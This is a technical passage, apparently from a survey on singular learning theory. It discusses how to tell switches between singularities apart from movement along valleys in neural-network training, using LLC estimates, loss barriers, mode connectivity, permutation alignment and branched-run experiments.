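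They checked this by estimating the LLC of the fully trained networks, with nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. They took the estimates for networks trained on many tasks, which were similar to one another, as the LLC of ridge regression. The estimates for memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed the ridge value at about the point where the detour first appeared. This matches the prediction, although the estimates stopped rising above 32 tasks, possibly because the networks only approximated the memorising predictor.

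The researchers estimated the LLC for ridge regression using other networks, trained on other data, rather than networks from the middle of the runs that made the detour. When they estimated the LLC throughout training, some runs with a moderate number of tasks had a spike near the step with the lowest loss on new tasks, but the spike was weaker or absent in runs with more tasks. Nearly all the estimates fell later in training, which may have hidden any rise caused by the change of solution. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear whether the networks at the end of training are the solutions that guide the earlier part of the run.

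It is also uncertain whether ridge regression is near a critical point in these runs. A blend of the two predictors that is a fraction s memorising and the rest ridge regression has (1 − s)² times the extra loss of ridge regression, so moving a tenth of the way towards memorising removes 19% of the extra loss. The loss therefore falls immediately on leaving ridge regression, unless no small change in the weights moves the predictions in that direction, as at the saddle of (ab − 1)². Without evidence of such an obstacle, the run may have passed ridge regression on a continuous slope, changing from one kind of solution to another without a switch in the sense of singular learning theory.

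Above the threshold, the networks never moved away from the ridge regression solution, although the free energy formula predicts that the memorising solution should eventually be favoured at any finite number of tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest several reasons, including too little capacity, too little training, and a loss of the network's ability to change. Or training may not follow the posterior, as in the toy model of superposition.

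The evidence for a change of function is strong, because there are known predictors at both ends and the loss on new tasks independently confirms the change. The evidence that the LLCs differ at the two ends is moderate, and the evidence that the run stopped near a singularity in between is weak.

### Equal functions at different singularities

The crossing axes of x²y⁴ give the clearest example of a switch between singularities that comparing outputs cannot detect. If the prediction is xy² times the input and the correct output is always zero, the distance between the functions at (0, 1) and (1, 0) is zero. The LLCs at these points still differ, so a run from one to the other switches singularities.

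Function distance is generally less informative when loss is low. With squared error, if two checkpoints each have a loss within 0.01 of the lowest possible, the mean squared distance between their predictions on the training distribution is at most 0.04, whichever singularities they are near.

The measured distance also depends on which inputs are used. Grokking changes a network's answers on new examples but hardly at all on its training examples. When the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues got worse on unusually large inputs, it may have stayed in the same valley. A large distance on rare inputs can therefore occur without a switch between singularities, and a switch can occur even if the distance is zero on every input.

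## Weight-space distance, loss barriers and branched runs

Two checkpoints can also be compared by the distance between their weights or by the loss barrier between them. The loss barrier is the maximum amount by which the loss along a path between the checkpoints, usually a straight line, exceeds the value interpolated between the endpoint losses. Both measures can give false positives and false negatives when used to detect a switch between singularities.

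### Long distances and high barriers without a switch

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both minimize the loss (ab − 1)². They compute the same function and lie 9.0 apart. Along the straight line between them, the product ab rises to 3.025 at the midpoint, where the loss is 4.10. The curve b = 1/a joins the same points at zero loss and is only about 1% longer. The barrier appears because the set of minima is curved and the straight line leaves it.

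The barrier's height depends only on r, the ratio between the two values of a, and equals ((r + 1/r − 2)/4)². A ratio of 2 gives a barrier of 0.016, and a ratio of 100 gives about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) also derives cases in which the barrier between equivalent minima has no upper limit.

Swapping hidden units has a similar effect, since exchanging all the weights of two units in a layer leaves the function unchanged. The earlier network with two heads multiplies its input by a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Moving the weights (1, 1) from the first head to the second covers a distance of 2. Halfway along the straight line, all four weights are ½ and the loss is 0.25. A curved path avoids this barrier. If both weights of the first head equal cos θ and both weights of the second equal sin θ, the multiplier stays at 1. The LLC is ½ at both ends.

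Sometimes every path between two points crosses a loss barrier, even though moving between them is not a switch between singularities. For example, any path between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on the valley's two branches, must reach a loss of 1.

### Switches that go downhill all the way

It is just as easy to mistake a switch between singularities for movement along a valley, because a switch doesn't always cross a loss barrier. For example, a run that leaves the saddle at the origin and settles at (1, 1) goes downhill all the way, so the loss between the two checkpoints never rises above its starting value.

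The size of a barrier also depends on the baseline subtracted from the peak along the path. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the mean of the two endpoints. This works for trained networks of similar quality, but checkpoints on either side of a loss drop have different losses. The table applies three versions of the barrier measure to the straight line between the endpoints of moves from earlier sections.

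| Move | Switch? | Rise above the higher endpoint | Excess over the interpolated losses | Excess over the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) on the floor | No | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| (1, 1) to (−1, −1) | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two heads exchange weights | No | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Descent from (10, 0.2) to (10, 0.1) | No | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Saddle at (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Yes | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
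| x²y⁴, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) | Yes | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 5-gon with unused bias −0.1 to 5+ | Yes | 0 | 0.0038 | 0.0035 |

No threshold in any column separates the switches from the other moves, and the highest barriers occur in moves that are not switches. A barrier measured from the mean of the two endpoint losses is at least half the loss drop, whatever happened between the endpoints.

When the loss drops between checkpoints, subtracting the interpolated losses is more informative. The saddle escape has a small excess of 0.13 because the surface curves downwards near a saddle, while the wall of a quadratic valley curves upwards and has none. Even if the loss never rises along the line, an excess shows that it is not convex between the checkpoints. But the excess can be tiny for a real switch, as it is for the 5-gon, and descending an irregular wall could also produce one.

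### What curved paths can and cannot settle

The straight line between two trained networks can cut across a bend in a valley, so researchers also search for curved paths. AutoNEB (Draxler et al., 2018) places points along the straight line, then moves them to lower the loss at each while keeping their spacing. It adds more points wherever the loss between neighbours is too high. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes a simpler search for networks trained to satisfy physical equations. It found high barriers on the straight lines between solutions, but the loss stayed flat along curves with one bend.

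A flat curved path between two solutions shows that the barrier on the straight line doesn't separate them, but they can still be at different kinds of singularity, as on the two crossing axes where x²y⁴ is zero.

Flat curved paths may also be too common to be informative. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, describes theoretical work showing that networks with enough spare capacity always have such paths. The construction moves one solution into unused units, then gradually replaces it with the other. If most minima are connected in this way, a path between two checkpoints reveals little about them.

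Failing to find a path is even weaker evidence, because success depends on the search method. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) looked for paths between independently trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and between independently trained NanoCLIP networks, which match images to captions. On AutoNEB's path between the NanoCLIP networks, the training loss reached 6.69. The paper's own method, which moves a few layers at a time and retrains after every move, kept the loss at or below 0.09. The searches took 59 hours for the diffusion model and 77 hours for NanoCLIP on a single graphics card.

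A network's behaviour can change along a path of nearly constant loss. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each of 41 diffusion models along their path. The intermediate models generally produced worse images than the endpoint models by a standard quality score, although their training loss was about the same.

Yao and colleagues connect these results to singular learning theory, in which connected sets of equally good parameters arise naturally. But the theory describes valleys locally, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) points out that it does not by itself establish that low-loss regions are connected globally. Repeatedly finding low-loss paths supports the conjecture of global connectivity but does not prove it.

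### Permutation alignment

Permutation alignment corrects for swapped units by reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible. Researchers then measure the barrier again. If the barrier disappears, the two networks were in the same low-loss region, apart from the order of their units.

If the barrier remains after alignment, the result is ambiguous. The algorithms find a good reordering, but not necessarily the best one. The barrier between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) does not come from the order of units, so no permutation can remove it. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) found that alignment left large barriers between ResNet-20 image classifiers of standard and double width. Earlier demonstrations of barriers near zero after alignment used networks 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline.

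Swapped units are less likely to explain a loss barrier between two networks that start from the same weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same ResNet-20 that differed only in a small early change to the weights, and alignment did not reduce the barriers between them at all. They conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions, partly because the networks' internal representations also differed, and differed more when the barriers were higher.

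### Curvature barriers on flat paths

A run may fail to follow a path even when the path is flat. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain this with a two-parameter loss, ½·g(y)·x², in which the floor is the line x = 0 and g(y) is the curvature across it. With uniform noise of strength T, x fluctuates with a variance of T/g(y). The average slope along y is then ½·g′(y)·T/g(y), so the run behaves as if the floor had a height of

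(T/2) · log g(y)

Di Carlo and colleagues give T · log g(y), apparently because they dropped the ½ when differentiating. Restoring it halves the force without changing its direction. Noise pushes the run towards the flatter parts of the valley floor, and a steep stretch between two flat ones acts as what they call an entropic barrier.

To look for such barriers, they trained image classifiers from different random seeds on CIFAR-10 and connected them with paths found by AutoNEB. The training loss was often lower along the paths than at their ends. The curvature, measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or its trace, rose sharply towards the middle.

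Curvature can rise as a run gets closer to the valley floor, as happens when the learning rate decays, so the lower loss might explain the higher curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues argue against this because the loss fell only between the first two points of the path, while the curvature kept rising. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that AutoNEB searches for a path with low loss rather than low curvature, so a flatter path may exist nearby.

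They then started networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, returning the weights to the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back towards the ends, even where this raised the loss. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise causes the force. Without the return step, SGD moved away from the path in other directions, so the experiment measures the force along one path but doesn't show where an ordinary run would go.

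An entropic barrier makes a move along the valley floor unlikely, but it does not mark a change of singularity, because it comes from the steepness of the valley walls, which does not affect the LLC.

### Jumps between basins as regularisation changes

Another way to find separate basins is to change the loss gradually and watch for jumps. A three-layer version of the example shows how this works:

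(abc − 1)² + (δ/2)(a² + b² + c²)

For small δ, the best solution has a product abc close to 1, and the product shrinks as δ grows. At δ = 0.79 the product is ½, and the solution with all weights at zero becomes equally good. The error (the loss without the penalty) of the best solution then jumps from 0.25 to 1. A run that follows the original minimum stays there until the minimum disappears at δ = 0.94. With two layers there is no jump, because the product shrinks smoothly to zero at δ = 2.

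Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, found jumps of this kind in handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 128 units. As they raised the penalty, the error jumped at five main points, and at each one the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Just before the fourth jump, the curvature of the error in one direction fell below zero. This fits their explanation that a region of downward curvature separates the two basins.

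Three networks that started from different minima produced indistinguishable curves, with jumps at the same distances from the origin. Distance from the origin was informative here because swapping units doesn't change it and the penalty removes the freedom to rescale weights.

Ersoy and colleagues also replaced the origin with the weights of another trained network, so that the penalty pulled one solution towards another. The error stayed nearly constant along the way, fluctuating by about a hundredth of the error from random guessing. The method can therefore find both boundaries and flat paths.

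The jumps show that the landscape has separate basins in which the network has different abilities. A training run at a fixed penalty might not pass through the same basins in reverse, because it follows the gradient over time, whereas these experiments retrained the network to convergence at every penalty strength.

### Branched runs from a shared checkpoint

A branched run starts from a checkpoint of an earlier run and changes one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this a forked-run experiment and lists SGD noise, data order and the random seed as factors to vary.

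Frankle and colleagues used this design to find out when training settles on a region of parameter space. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and image distortions. They measured the error (the share of misclassified images) at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two final sets of weights, for three initialisations with three comparisons each. They counted the network as stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line.

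| Network | Dataset | Stable when branched from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These results are for test error. On the training set, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branching point tested. Because copies that branch later have less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with full-length training after the branch, and the results were indistinguishable from the originals.

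This design shows when noise stops affecting which connected region a run ends in. The run may still move between valleys after that point, because every copy could pass through the same sequence of saddles and end in the same region.

Yunis examined these regions more closely by training many copies from one checkpoint. When the checkpoint came after an early point in training, random mixtures of the copies' final weights had a lower loss than the copies, while similar random changes around a single copy nearly always raised the loss. The copies were about as far from one another as they had travelled since the branch, so networks can be far apart without a loss barrier between them. In networks that did not fit their training data perfectly, the copies agreed on fewer correct answers than their individual accuracy would suggest.

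Two measures of convexity, one based on the Hessian, showed no visible change when the connected region first appeared. Yunis suggests that runs commit to a region gradually, so the start of linear connectivity should not be taken as the time of a switch.

To remove all noise, Kwok and colleagues slightly changed the weights of one copy, then trained both copies on identical batches with identical distortions. In ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start produced a large loss barrier between the copies at the end of training. The same changes had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only changes as large as 10% of the network's initial scale produced a barrier.

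In the image classifiers tested, copies that were farther apart tended to have higher barriers between them. In the language models, which were fine-tuned (trained further on a new task), distance and barrier had little or no correlation, and more pre-training sometimes made the models less stable. The stability thresholds from image classifiers are therefore a poor guide to when a language model settles into a solution.

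### Testing one loss drop with branches

The same design can test a single loss drop. No published study seems to have used it to tell the two events apart, so the procedure below combines the experiments above with predictions from the small examples.

1. Save the weights, the optimiser's internal state and the position in the learning rate schedule at several checkpoints: early on the plateau, just before the drop, and after it.
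2. Rerun from each checkpoint with nothing changed, to confirm that the drop recurs.
3. Start several branches that differ only in data order, and others that differ only by a small random change to the weights, on identical batches.
4. Start further branches with a lower or higher learning rate, and skip any scheduled cut in some of them.
5. Record whether each branch drops, at which step, and by how much.
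6. Lower the end of every branch to the floor with small steps on all the data. Then compare the losses, the functions and the barriers between the ends.

Changing one factor at a time helps identify the source of instability. For example, *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) fixes the SGD noise so that any instability must come from the data.

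| Outcome | What it supports | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The loss drops only in branches that cut the learning rate | Less bouncing in the same valley | Lower noise lets the run enter a narrow region it could not stay in before |
| All branches drop at nearly the same step and their ends connect | The branches had already committed before the branching point | Either a descent or a switch that had already begun |
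| All branches drop, but at widely different steps | Escape from a saddle | Slow movement over some other nearly flat stretch |
| Some branches drop and others stay on the plateau | A switch that depends on chance | Branches that stopped too early |
| All branches drop, but their ends do not connect | Noise chose between several regions | Equivalent copies of one solution |

In the small example, adding 0.005 to both weights at (0.01, 0.01), close to the saddle, makes the loss halve about 0.20 time units earlier. The same change at (0.1, 0.1), where the loss has fallen only to 0.98, makes it halve about 0.025 units earlier. If a run is escaping a saddle, the spread in drop times should therefore shrink quickly as the branching point approaches the drop. The procedure needs several branching points because a single late one could make a saddle escape look like a steady descent.

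A random change near the saddle can also make both weights negative, and that branch then settles near (−1, −1) instead of (1, 1). The loss drops by the same amount on both branches, and they compute the same function even though a loss barrier of 1 separates their endpoints. So a barrier counts as evidence that the branches reached different solutions only after the functions and LLC estimates at the two endpoints have been compared.

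Branches with a lower learning rate can help separate some of the mechanisms. With half the learning rate, a descent or a saddle escape should take about twice as many steps, because both mainly follow the gradient. In a noisy run, the saddle escape takes somewhat more than twice as long, because the smaller noise also leaves the run closer to the saddle at the start. Drift driven by label noise should take about four times as many steps, because it needs about 1/η² steps to move the run a visible distance. If the run has to jump a barrier, it may never cross at the lower rate. These ratios apply to SGD at a constant learning rate, and Adam may scale differently.

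The number of branches limits what one can conclude. If all 20 branches drop, the true share that would fail to drop could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If there are only nine branches and all of them drop, it could be as high as 28%. Branches started on a plateau also need to run well past the point where the original run dropped, since some may drop later.

The hardest case to resolve is when the loss drops at the same time in every branch and all the ends connect. Taking the checkpoint from before the drop and lowering it to the floor, as for the LLC estimates, can reveal a descent. If the lowered checkpoint stops at a higher loss than the ends, the run has either changed singularity or moved down a sloping floor. Further branches from the lowered checkpoint can distinguish the two. On a sloping floor, all of them should start to improve immediately. At a saddle,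 their loss should stay flat for different lengths of time before it falls, and at a local minimum they should stay where they are unless the noise is strong enough to push them out.
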